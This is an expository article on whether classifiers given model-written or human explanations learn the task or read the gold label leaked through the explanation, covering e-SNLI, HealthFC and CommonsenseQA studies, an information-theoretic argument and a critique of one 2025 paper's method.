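# Do classifiers given model-written explanations learn the task or read the label from the explanation?

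## What explanation-augmented inputs are and how a label can leak through them

A text classifier is a model that reads a piece of text and assigns it one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Researchers train it on examples that come with a correct answer, called the gold label, and then measure its accuracy on new examples. Many have also tried giving the classifier a sentence or two, along with the text, on why the text has its label. This passage is called a rationale or an explanation, and the person or language model that writes it is the explainer. The original text with the rationale attached is an explanation-augmented input.

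Accuracy often rises when classifiers receive explanation-augmented inputs. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025), a study from the Technical University of Munich, reported that explanations written by language models improved performance about as much as human ones on two datasets. The reason for such gains is less clear. The explanation may have supplied a fact or a step of reasoning that the classifier lacked. Or there may have been label leakage, in which the explanation's wording, order or style gives away the answer, so the classifier no longer has to work from the text.

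### One pair of sentences, three classifiers

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of labeling how one sentence, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral if it does neither. For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" have the label contradiction, with the explanation "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

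Three classifiers can work on this example, each with a different input. The input-only classifier receives the premise and the hypothesis. The input-plus-rationale classifier receives the pair and the explanation. The rationale-only classifier receives just the sentence about sticks and hands. This last classifier has no practical use except measurement, since any accuracy it reaches above chance must come from the explanation. A reported gain is normally the difference between the input-plus-rationale classifier and the input-only one, which doesn't show where the gain came from.

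The example comes from e-SNLI, a dataset that Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built on the 570,000 sentence pairs of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the explanations, and they could see the premise, the hypothesis and the gold label. Their explanations are therefore label-guided, whereas an explainer that sees only the input produces label-free ones.

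The instructions made a link between explanation and label likely. Workers first highlighted the words that mattered, and the rules for this depended on the label. They could mark words only in the hypothesis for a neutral pair, but had to mark some in both sentences for a contradiction. They then had to use at least half of the highlighted words in the explanation. Camburu and colleagues also asked for explanations that would make sense to someone who had not read the pair. Some workers used formulas, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs. The researchers considered these uninformative, so they searched for close matches to a list of templates and had workers redo the 11% of explanations they found.

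Looser versions of the same habits remain. One of the paper's neutral examples reads "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", and in one of its entailment examples, leaning over a truck "implies" touching it. A reader who knows only that "does not imply" signals neutral and "implies" signals entailment would label both correctly. This rule fails on the stick example, but a trained network can combine hundreds of such regularities.

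Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, without the premise or hypothesis, and it reached 96.83% accuracy on the SNLI test set. InferSent, a sentence-encoding network of the same general design that read the premise and hypothesis instead, reached only 84.01%.

Both networks predate today's language models, but the pattern held with a stronger model. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained all three classifiers on e-SNLI, starting each from the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a Google language model.

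| Classifier | What it receives | Accuracy on e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Input-only | Premise and hypothesis | 90.95% |
| Rationale-only | Human explanation | 97.67% |
| Input plus rationale | Premise, hypothesis and human explanation | 98.72% |

The reported gain from explanations would be 7.77 points, but a classifier given only the explanation already scores 6.72 points higher than the input-only one. Adding the pair to the explanation raises the score by only about one more point.

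High rationale-only accuracy may come from the content of the explanations rather than from verbal tics. A good explanation of a contradiction often contains the contradiction, and a careful human could also label the stick example from its explanation alone. Some explanations don't determine the label without the input. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why a woman being in the park entails that a person is in the park and why it contradicts there being no person in the park. Such explanations are evidently rare in e-SNLI.

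### Shortcuts in text written for a label

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world settings. In shortcut learning, a model learns such a rule instead of the intended one. An ordinary test set cannot expose this, because its examples share the regularities of the training examples.

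A rationale shortcut is a learned rule for reading the label off the explanation, and it fails once the explanations change or disappear. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) show how readily a classifier learns rules of this kind. They took short texts labelled with one of four emotions and inserted the word "honestly" more often the more excited the label. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, scored 91.4% after training on these texts. When the researchers reversed the pattern in the test set, it scored 20.3%, which is below chance. They also tested a style cue, using formal and casual rewrites instead of the inserted word, and accuracy fell from 89.1% to 30.2%. The researchers planted these cues and made them strong, so the drops in accuracy can't be used to estimate the effect in natural data.

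An explainer that is given the label can add cues to it even when not instructed to. SNLI's hypotheses already contained some because crowd workers wrote them to fit labels, producing one caption that was definitely true of a picture, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the same instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A BERT classifier that read only the hypothesis, and so could not judge its relation to the premise, identified the label 86% to 96% of the time, against 72% for the human-written hypotheses. The models often repeated phrases. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 pairs, and "swimming" indicated contradiction 92% of the time. A simple classifier whose only features were ten selected words exceeded 60% accuracy on every model's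 data. These texts are hypotheses rather than explanations, but a label-guided explainer also writes text to fit a given label.

Recent language models still use such cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, wrote new NLI items that no model could have seen, some in the style of the MNLI benchmark and some without its familiar cues. When they deleted all the nouns, eight recent models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the cue-free ones. When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the cue-free items. With the text intact, every model scored 93% or more on the cue-free items, so the models could draw the inferences but still used cues when they were available. A classifier that can do the task may therefore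 still read the label from an explanation.

### Where a gain can come from

Adding an explanation to the input can raise a classifier's accuracy in at least five ways. Only some of them help the classifier learn or apply the target concept, which in NLI is the rule that relates a premise and hypothesis to their label.

| Source of the gain | Illustration on the stick pair | Does the classifier learn the target concept? |
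|---|---|---|
| Gold label passed on by an explainer that saw it | The explainer has "contradiction" on screen and writes that the sentences conflict | No |
| The explainer's own guess | A model without the label decides that the sentences conflict and writes so | No; the explainer did the task |
| Cues of style or order | Explanations of contradictions tend to open in the same way | No |
| Background knowledge the classifier lacked | Holding a stick occupies a hand | Yes, if the classifier applies it to the pair |
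| Extra text or computation | Additional words give the model more steps before it answers | Only if the added steps work on the pair |

The clearest artefact is an explanation that reveals the gold label, because nobody has that label in real use. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, warned that free-form human explanations for NLI and question answering tend to reveal the label directly. Someone may then mistake the benefit of human labelling for an improvement in the model.

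Leakage is harder to judge when the explanation contains the explainer's guess rather than the gold label. If a large language model works out the answer without seeing the gold label and includes it in the rationale, a small classifier that copies the answer becomes more accurate, and the improvement persists in real use. This may be useful in practice, but the classifier has learned to rely on a more accurate one, so its accuracy will rise and fall with the explainer's. An explanation's style and order can also reveal an answer. For example, the same opening phrase can indicate the gold label in one dataset and the explainer's guess in another.

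When people say that explanations help a classifier, most mean that the explanations supply background knowledge. Using that knowledge counts as learning the task only when the classifier combines it with the input. If the classifier instead learns that explanations about hands accompany contradictions, it has learned a rationale shortcut, even if the explanations are sound.

The last row of the table is plausible because text with no content can improve a language model's answers. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) added spaces, full stops, dashes and other filler to multiple-choice questions and recorded gains of up to 12.4 percentage points, mostly in smaller models, though too much of one filler, a padding token, severely hurt most of them. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), fifty counting tokens raised the Kimi model's accuracy on sums of two recalled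 facts from 27.3% to 35.6%. The tokens helped when placed between the question and the answer but had no effect before the question. An explanation appended to an input occupies the same position, so some of its benefit could come from letting the model do more computation before it answers. Both experiments used generative models that answer questions, and a fine-tuned classifier may benefit less.

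### What an explanation can add, in symbols

Information theory gives a sharp form to the difference between label-guided and label-free rationales. Let X be the input, Y the gold label and R the rationale, each varying from example to example. Write p(y|x) for the probability that an example with input x has label y. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains for a reader who knows the input and makes the best possible use of it:

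H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y|x)

The sum runs over all combinations of input and label. The conditional mutual information I(Y;R|X) is the amount by which the rationale reduces that remaining uncertainty:

I(Y;R|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,R)

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), a textbook-style introduction, describes such a quantity as the value of knowing one thing for predicting another when you already know a third.

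Now suppose that the explainer sees only X. It may choose its words partly at random, but its choice does not depend on the label once the input is fixed, so p(r|x, y) = p(r|x). Bayes' rule then gives

p(y|x, r) = p(y|x) · p(r|x, y) / p(r|x) = p(y|x)

Given the input X, the probabilities of the labels Y are the same with the rationale R as without it, so H(Y|X,R) = H(Y|X) and I(Y;R|X) = 0. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) uses this step to prove the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it contains about another variable.

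If the explainer is given both X and Y, p(r|x, y) may differ from p(r|x), and the rationale can carry up to H(Y|X) of information about the label beyond what the input provides. It carries the full amount when the input and rationale together determine the label, as they do when the rationale states it. For example, if careful annotators split evenly between neutral and contradiction on a pair, knowing the pair leaves one bit of uncertainty about which label the dataset records. A label-guided explainer can remove all of that uncertainty with a single word, while a label-free explainer can't remove any of it, however capable it is.

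SNLI probably contains many such pairs. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 SNLI pairs by hand and agreed with the dataset's label on 92.7% of them. The T5 classifier given human explanations matched the dataset's label 98.72% of the time. The samples differ, and 300 pairs are few, but the six-point gap suggests that the classifier is probably getting information that isn't in the pairs.

A label-free rationale can still help a real classifier. It adds zero Shannon information about the label beyond what the input contains, so an ideal reader would gain nothing from it, but real classifiers fall well short of that ideal. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) compare an encrypted message with its decrypted text. The two carry the same Shannon information, but only the decrypted text is of practical use to a reader with limited computing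 power. Their measure of usable information, V-information, captures this difference. An explainer can similarly make information in the input easier for a classifier to use. Any gain from a label-free rationale must then come from knowledge stored in the explainer or from computation it performed. Measurements based on a particular model's probabilities also pick up this kind of help. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) uses the same formula to measure what a chain of reasoning adds about an answer, but estimates the entropies from a language model's own predictions, so the result can be positive even when the Shannon quantity is zero.

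The zero rules out only leakage of the gold label. An explanation can still reveal the explainer's guess at the label, because that guess is a function of the input.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on label-guided rationales by giving it label-free ones. The classifier had learned from e-SNLI pairs with human explanations, and they fed it explanations from a separate model trained to write them from the pair alone. It had scored 7.77 points higher with human explanations than a classifier given no explanation, but with the generated ones it scored 1.63 points lower, at about 89.3%. A classifier that read only the generated explanations scored 89.11%, so including the premise and hypothesis added only about 0.2 points. The input-plus-rationale classifier had apparently learned to take its answer from the explanation, whether or not the explanation was right. A weak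 explainer contributed to the loss, so the test does not settle whether better label-free rationales could help.

### Explainers that have memorised the answers

The argument for I(Y;R|X) = 0 assumes that the label can affect the rationale only through the input. This assumption fails if the language model was trained on the test set, including its labels. The model can then recall the label for a test input and write a rationale that is in effect label-guided, even though the prompt doesn't include the label.

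Language models may have seen SNLI items during training. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, list development or test items from both SNLI and e-SNLI among the contents of C4, the Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama, four large training corpora for language models. Any overlap is enough for an entry in their list, and overlap need not lead to recall. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained small BERT models on Wikipedia mixed with labelled test examples. With 200 copies of each example from a sentiment dataset, accuracy was almost 40 points higher on seen examples than on unseen ones. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, the model still showed some memory of the labels but gained less than one point from it. More recently, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign that exposure to an NLI item's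 source text made four open models more robust on that item, though they could not exclude memorisation in commercial models with undisclosed training data.

Reading the rationales will not reveal the problem. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) compared models' accuracy on questions they had seen in training and questions they had not, while cutting their written reasoning progressively shorter. The accuracy gap between the two groups widened as the reasoning got shorter, and the full reasoning masked the memorisation. An explainer that remembers the answer can likewise write a fluent, well-argued rationale for it. The assumption is safest when the test items are newer than the explainer's training data.

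## Explanations written with the answer in the prompt

Language models write explanations far more cheaply than people do, and researchers now use them to add explanations to datasets that have none. Some researchers show the model the gold label along with the input and instruct it not to include the label in its explanation. Showing the label helps because a model without it has to solve the task before it can explain the answer. In *FLamE*, Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023) found that even the largest GPT-3 model struggled to write reasonable explanations without the label.

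Label-guided explanations are therefore a sensible way to annotate a dataset. They become a problem when researchers attach them to test items and treat the rise in accuracy as evidence that explanations help. Mahdi Dhaini, Juraj Vladika and colleagues did this in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* and concluded that model-written explanations can significantly improve classifiers.

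### What the explainers and classifiers received

Dhaini and colleagues used two datasets, e-SNLI and HealthFC. They drew 840 pairs from e-SNLI, with equal numbers of entailment, neutral and contradiction. HealthFC holds 750 health claims from an Austrian fact-checking website, such as whether vitamin C prevents colds. The site's medical team judges each claim against clinical studies. Vladika, Schneider and Matthes (2024) mapped these judgements to three verdicts in *HealthFC*, with 202 claims supported, 125 refuted and 423 labelled as not having enough information. Each claim comes with up to five evidence sentences, used as the premise, and a short summary by the medical team, used as the human explanation.

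GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral wrote explanations. Each model wrote one sentence per item from instructions alone (zero-shot) and another when also given four examples from the dataset (few-shot).

Two groups of classifiers then received the explanations. The first group was BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT, which are small enough to retrain with little compute. Dhaini and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%, rotating the split five times so that every item was in the test set once. The second group, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, had no training on the task. These models received a prompt containing the pair, the explanation and an instruction to use the explanation.

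The paper's appendix reproduces the prompt for the explainers. The prompt gives the premise and hypothesis, followed by the gold label as a number and a key (entailment is 0, neutral 1, contradiction 2). Further down, it contains an instruction that the explanation "should not explicitly hint at the label or contain the label itself". The HealthFC prompt has the same structure.

The paper does not state outright that the explainer was given the gold label of each test item, but the method leaves no real alternative. The researchers used one prompt template per dataset and setting, and they generated explanations for the whole dataset before splitting it. The prompted models had no training phase, so every explanation they received belonged to a test item. The paper also explains that hints were banned to avoid biasing the evaluation "during inference", that is, at test time.

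### Gains for fine-tuned classifiers, losses for prompted ones

The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same classifiers without explanations. The model-written explanations are the zero-shot ones. The figures for human explanations are calculated by subtracting one of the paper's two comparisons from the other.

| Explainer | Fine-tuned, e-SNLI | Fine-tuned, HealthFC | Prompted, e-SNLI | Prompted, HealthFC |
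|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | +29.0 | +2.7 | +15.5 | −9.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | +19.4 | +4.6 | −7.1 | −7.6 |
| Mixtral | +11.9 | +5.6 | −12.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | +11.3 | +6.0 | −10.0 | +5.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +8.7 | +3.9 | −15.5 | −4.3 |

The few-shot explanations gave similar results. Across both settings, the fine-tuned classifiers gained 8.3 to 19.4 points on e-SNLI and 3.7 to 7.0 on HealthFC. The prompted models lost 7.1 to 15.5 points on e-SNLI with model-written explanations. On HealthFC, only Llama's explanations raised their accuracy.

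The paper's abstract calls the model-written explanations highly competitive with human ones. That is fair for HealthFC but too strong for e-SNLI, where the human explanations added about ten points more than the best model's. The HealthFC gains are uncertain, though, because their standard deviations (3.4 to 6.2 points) are about as large as the gains.

The 29-point gain from human explanations on e-SNLI also shows that the fine-tuned classifiers were weak without them. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so their average before the gain must have been 71% or less. T5 reached about 91% without explanations after training on the full dataset, but each classifier here had only 672 training pairs, probably too few to learn the task well. With so little training data, any cue that is easier to learn than the task could raise a classifier's accuracy a lot.

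### Why the instruction fails

One HealthFC claim, with the verdict "supported", asks whether masks reduce coronavirus infections when a large proportion of the population wears them. GPT-4o mini's explanation cites the evidence and ends by suggesting that masks "could indeed help reduce infections". That sentence technically follows the instruction because it contains no label word, but few readers would mistake the verdict.

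Other explainers did not even avoid forms of the word "support". Four of the paper's eight model-written explanations of the mask claim contain "supports", "supporting" or "supported", including Llama's "is supported by the evidence".

The instruction to hide the label is nearly impossible to follow, because an explanation of why the evidence supports a claim has to convey that it does. Only a sentence that fits all three labels equally well would hide the label completely, and it would explain nothing. Some of the explanations do partly obscure the label. With examples in its prompt, Gemma wrote that the evidence sentences "do not explicitly state" whether the effect is significant when many people wear masks. That reads like an explanation for "not enough information", although the prompt gave the label as "supported".

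Searching the explanations for label words would catch only the most obvious leaks. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a search of human-written explanations for words such as "addicted" where the label was addiction. It found leakage in 5.6% of the explanations for expert-annotated test items and 8% of those for novice-annotated ones, and concluded that most explanations do not easily reveal the label. GPT-4o mini's sentence about masks would pass the same check, so the percentages are best read as a lower limit on leakage.

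Other prompts forbid the explainer to mention that it was given the label. *Minerva* (2026), a method for training models to analyse cyber threats, supplies the correct labels and bans phrases such as "given the answer" from the justification. This hides where the label came from but leaves the label in the text. That is harmless when producing training examples, as *Minerva* does, but would not be harmless in a test input.

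Seeing the answer can also change how a model organises its text. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning that models wrote with and without seeing the answer. With the answer, 47.4% of the texts stated it within the first fifth, compared with 26.6% without it. Telling the models to derive the answer first lowered the figure to 36.0%, which removed only about half of the difference.

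### Extra information or a leaked label

Dhaini and colleagues explain their results without appealing to label leakage. They think the explanations supply useful information, which the fine-tuned classifiers learn to use because they train on it. The e-SNLI explanations are small logical arguments, which the researchers compare to the step-by-step reasoning of large language models. They suggest that these arguments conflict with the prompted models' own reasoning and so reduce accuracy. The HealthFC explanations are closer to summaries, which they think help by adding background knowledge.

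The clash does not account for the results with human explanations, which are also logical arguments ("If the man is reading a paper, he is reading a newspaper") yet raised the prompted models' accuracy on e-SNLI by 15.5 points. Leakage accounts for this gain more easily. Human e-SNLI explanations reveal the label even to a classifier that sees nothing else, and much of what reveals it is in plain English that any capable reader can use. The model-written explanations, by contrast, came from models instructed to hide the label.

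Those orders might also explain the prompted models' losses. In the paper's e-SNLI example, a man leans on a pay phone while reading a paper, and the hypothesis, labeled entailment, is that he is standing and holding a newspaper. In its few-shot explanation, Gemma writes only that the paper "could be a newspaper". A model that reads this literally could reasonably answer neutral. A classifier trained on hundreds of Gemma's explanations could learn which label usually accompanies such phrasing. This is a conjecture from a handful of examples, but it could be tested by counting how often the prompted models switched to neutral.

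The HealthFC results give a different reason to doubt that explanations help by adding background knowledge. The explainer received the same claim and evidence sentences as the classifier, plus the label, so it could add only the label and whatever it had retained from training. The human summaries could add more, since they condense an entire article of which the classifier saw at most five sentences. If new information were driving the gains, the summaries should have helped most. They added 2.7 points for the fine-tuned classifiers, less than any model's explanations did, and lowered the prompted models' scores by 9 points on average.

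The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the human summaries, which average 40 words and are often hedged. The one on masks, for example, includes the caveat that nobody can quantify the protective effect precisely. One direct sentence may be easier for a small classifier to use.

The two datasets also differ greatly in how much their human explanations reveal about the label. Vladika and colleagues measured DeBERTa's macro F1 on HealthFC, a score from 0 to 100 that weights the three verdicts equally. It was 39.3 with the claim alone, 51.2 with the human summary as evidence and 81.9 with the annotated evidence sentences. So the summaries convey the verdict only weakly, at least to a classifier of this kind, whereas the human explanations in e-SNLI nearly always reveal the label. The gains for fine-tuned classifiers are also smaller on HealthFC (2.7 points) than on e-SNLI (29.0 points). Leakage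 would produce a difference in this direction, but two datasets can't establish a trend, and these two differ in many other ways.

The label may have influenced the evidence sentences too, because the annotators read each verdict before choosing them. A DeBERTa system that had to find its own evidence scored 65.1, and part of the drop must come from evidence it missed. But classifiers with and without explanations both receive the annotated sentences, so these sentences can't account for the difference between the two.

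Dhaini and colleagues also scored how closely the model-written explanations resembled the human ones and found that closer resemblance went with larger gains. On e-SNLI, GPT-4o mini's explanations shared the most words with the human ones and produced the largest improvement. The researchers treat resemblance as a sign of quality. But on e-SNLI, resembling the human explanations means resembling text that gives away the label, so leakage would produce the same correlation.

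### What the random-explanation control leaves open

As a check, Dhaini and colleagues also gave the classifiers explanations chosen at random from the dataset. The classifiers performed worse with these than with the real explanations, though the paper gives no figures. Dhaini and colleagues correctly concluded that the content of an explanation influences the prediction, but that content includes the label.

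The researchers observed a drop in accuracy with random explanations, but this would happen whether the classifier read the label off the explanation or reasoned from it. If the classifier ignored the premise and hypothesis and only read off the label, its accuracy would collapse, because a random explanation often comes from an item with a different label. The labels match about a third of the time in the balanced e-SNLI sample and about 42% of the time on HealthFC, where one verdict dominates. A classifier that reasoned carefully from each explanation would also do worse, because it would be reading about the wrong people or the wrong disease. *Beyond Surface Alignment* also reports a random-explanation baseline, which is ambiguous in the same way.

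The two accounts are easier to separate if the replacement explanation comes from another item with the same label. It is then irrelevant to the input but keeps whatever cues go with the label. In *FLamE*, Zhou and colleagues did this with GPT-3's explanations for e-SNLI pairs, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa changed only 7.5% of its predictions. Their system combined RoBERTa with a version that read no explanation, which would have made the predictions somewhat less likely to change. Even so, the result suggests that the explanation's relevance to the pair mattered little.

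A classifier given only the explanations would have been another easy addition to the study. If it had scored near chance (33% on the e-SNLI sample), any gain would have had to come from combining the explanations with the pair. A score close to that of the full classifier would have pointed to leakage.

Most real scores would fall between these extremes and be harder to interpret, because the model-written explanations restate parts of the premise and hypothesis, so a rationale-only classifier would also see some of the input. Rerunning the explainers with the label line deleted from the prompt would help. If GPT-4o mini's explanations still added 19 points, the gold label could not be the cause, although GPT-4o mini's own guess at the label might be. If the gain shrank, the difference would show how much the label had contributed.

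### Trained and prompted classifiers

The sharpest contrast in the study is that model-written e-SNLI explanations helped the fine-tuned classifiers but hurt the prompted models. Learned cues to the label would produce this pattern. During fine-tuning, each classifier saw 672 explanations with their gold labels, enough to learn which phrases a particular explainer uses with each label. The prompted models never saw such pairings and had to rely on what each explanation said. They would benefit only from cues that any reader understands, and the human explanations contain many of these.

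Several other differences could produce the same contrast. The prompted models are much larger and probably knew the task better beforehand, so a mediocre explanation could lower their accuracy more. Their prompt also included an instruction to use the explanation, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn to ignore a bad one. Training might also teach a small model to apply a sound argument to the pair, as Dhaini and colleagues suppose. Some evidence suggests that the plain meaning of the explanations mattered to both groups. GPT-4o mini's zero-shot e-SNLI explanations helped the fine-tuned classifiers most and hurt the prompted models least, while Gemma's helped the classifiers least and hurt the prompted models most. If only arbitrary cues mattered, there would be no reason to expect the two groups to agree.

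Isolating the effect of training would require testing a single model on the same explanations before and after fine-tuning. The same explainer would have to write these explanations, both with and without the label in its prompt.

### The same explainer with and without human labels

*A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this comparison, though on a different task. People often disagree about NLI pairs, and the goal was to predict how 100 annotators would divide their labels among entailment, neutral and contradiction. The researchers asked language models to write explanations for each of the three labels on 341 pairs, then gave each model a selection of its own explanations and had it estimate the distribution.

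Their terms "label-free" and "label-guided" refer to how they selected the explanations. The label-free selection always contained one explanation per label, so it did not show which label people preferred. The label-guided selection followed the choices of four expert annotators. If three had chosen entailment and one neutral, the model received three explanations for entailment and one for neutral.

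Chen and colleagues measured the distance between the estimated and actual distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match. Llama 3 scored 0.259 without explanations. Its estimates got worse with the label-free selection, at 0.295, and better with the label-guided one, at 0.234. GPT-4o improved slightly with the label-free selection, from 0.265 to 0.252, and much more with the label-guided one, to 0.192.

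They also trained RoBERTa on the estimated distributions and tested it on other pairs. The table gives its weighted F1, which is the average of the labels' F1 scores weighted by label frequency, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Explanations given to the language model | Estimates from Llama 3 | Estimates from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 52.1 |
| Model-written, label-free selection | 57.1 | 56.1 |
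| Model-written, label-guided selection | 62.6 | 59.8 |
| Human-written | 61.6 | 61.7 |

By this measure, label-free explanations bring roughly half the improvement that label-guided ones do, 4.9 of 10.4 points for Llama 3 and 4.0 of 7.7 for GPT-4o. But RoBERTa scored 59.4 when it trained directly on the four experts' labels, with no language model and no explanations, so most of the advantage of label-guided selection was available from the labels alone. Adding explanations and a language model raised that score by 3.2 points with Llama 3 and 0.4 with GPT-4o.

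Using the experts' labels is legitimate here because Chen and colleagues propose their method for datasets that already have a few human labels per item. They also tested whether the labels alone accounted for the results. They gradually replaced the human explanations in Llama 3's prompt with model-written ones that supported the same label but were written for other pairs. This made the estimates markedly worse, whereas substituting relevant model-written explanations changed them little. So Llama 3, working from a prompt, did use the content of the explanations about the pair. A similar swap hardly affected the fine-tuned RoBERTa in *FLamE*. The two experiments differ in task and design, but one would expect this contrast if classifiers learn to rely on label cues during training.

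### A 92% similarity on the items the explainer got right

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the wording of the two kinds of rationale. It studies whether models can judge if an image makes a message, such as "Make coffee at home", persuasive. Four large "teacher" models wrote rationales with the correct judgement in their prompts. Smaller models trained on these rationales and then wrote their own at test time, so the labels could not leak into the test inputs.

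Lee and colleagues worried that a teacher given the label might only be justifying it after the fact. They had the same teachers judge the images without the label and explain their decisions, then compared the two sets of rationales. The average similarity in meaning was 91.6% by SBERT and 91.8% by BERTScore. The researchers concluded that showing the label may have only a limited influence on the content of the rationales.

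These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because both rationales describe the same image and message and would share much of their meaning even if they reached opposite conclusions. The study does not report how similar a rationale for "persuasive" is to one for "unpersuasive" on the same image, so there is no baseline for interpreting the 92%. The average BERTScore was 51.4% after rescaling, which is meant to put unrelated text near zero. ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, averaged 40.3%. These scores leave plenty of room for differences in phrasing that a classifier could learn to associate with a label.

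The choice of items is also a problem. The researchers compared rationales only on items where the teacher had reached the correct judgement without the label, so that both rationales would explain the same decision. But on these items the label added nothing the teacher hadn't already worked out, so there was little reason for the rationales to differ.

Suppose an explainer judges 80 of 100 items correctly on its own. On those 80, its label-free and label-guided rationales support the same answer. On the other 20, the label-free rationales support the wrong answer and the label-guided ones support the right answer. A classifier that copies each rationale's conclusion would score 80% with label-free rationales and 100% with label-guided ones. Comparing the rationales on only the first 80 items would miss the cause of this 20-point gap, because the two kinds are nearly identical there.

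The share of excluded items may be large here because the task is evidently hard. Smaller models from the same four families classified only 50.6% to 65.2% of the images correctly before training, on a balanced scale where guessing gives 50%. The teachers are larger and presumably more accurate.

In a second check, Lee and colleagues edited the images to weaken the visual evidence that a label-guided rationale had cited. The teacher became less confident in its judgement in 74.5% of cases, compared with 53.5% after irrelevant edits, so the label-guided rationales do point to features that matter to the teacher's decision. Like the similarity analysis, this check used only images that the teacher had judged correctly. Neither covers the items that the teachers misjudged, where a label-guided rationale has to justify an answer the teacher would not have given. Lee and colleagues acknowledge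 this restriction for the similarity analysis and say that they cannot rule out after-the-fact justification.

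## Sentence order that gives the answer away

Human-written explanations for multiple-choice questions can also leak the answer, and in one widely used dataset the order of the sentences alone can reveal it. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found this while testing whether explanations help a small language model answer questions about everyday situations.

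The questions come from CommonsenseQA. One asks what you are waiting alongside when you're in a reception area. The options are motel, chair, hospital, people and hotels. Instead of a fixed set of labels, each question has its own options, and the gold label is the correct one. An explanation can therefore leak the label just by mentioning that option.

### Two sets of explanations for the same questions

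In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected the first set, CoS-E, to train CAGE, a system that writes its own explanations. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the question, the options and the correct answer. They highlighted the words in the question that justified the answer and then wrote a short explanation. The researchers rejected explanations of fewer than four words and had workers redo those that followed a template, such as "[answer] is the only correct option". In version 1.0, which has three options per question, 58% of the explanations still contained the correct answer.

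A BERT classifier scored 63.8% on this version without explanations and 89.8% with them. When it received the explanation and the options but not the question, it still scored 84.5%. Rajani and colleagues called the comparison unfair because the writers had seen the answers, and presented it only as an upper bound.

Shourya Aggarwal and colleagues released the second set, ECQA, in 2021. It covers version 1.11 of the questions, which has five options. Its explanations are much longer because they give reasons for the correct option and against each of the others. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 9 for CoS-E on the same version. For the reception question, the CoS-E explanation only joins the answer to the question, while the ECQA explanation states that people wait in reception areas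 and then rules out the motel, hotel, chair and hospital.

### Leakage and background knowledge

One member of Sun's team sorted all 1,221 explanations in the CoS-E development set by whether they leaked the answer and whether they added background knowledge that would help someone reach it. As a check, three of the researchers independently labeled 100 of the explanations. They agreed closely on leakage (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and moderately on background knowledge (0.65).

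| Leaks the answer | Adds knowledge | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 4.8% (59) | What would not be true of a basketball with a hole in it? "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." |
| Yes | Yes | 6.7% (82) | In which Spanish-speaking North American country can you get great coffee? "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country." |
| No | No | 43.7% (533) | Why would a person like a large house? "This word is most relevant" |
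| Yes | No | 44.8% (547) | Where will you find a cheap book? "discount shop retail shop" |

Just over half of the explanations leak the answer, and 88% add no knowledge. One sentence about rivers flowing through valleys appears 119 times but fits only one of the questions. Sun and colleagues suspect that workers used it as a placeholder.

ECQA explanations contain background knowledge more often than CoS-E explanations, but they also leak the answer more often. Crowd workers who compared the two sets on 120 questions found background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones, and judged that 83.3% of the ECQA explanations leaked the answer, against 43.3% for CoS-E. These figures are rough, since the workers often disagreed with one another (kappas of 0.26 to 0.43), but *RORA* (2024), an automatic score designed to withstand leakage, also ranks ECQA above CoS-E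 on quality.

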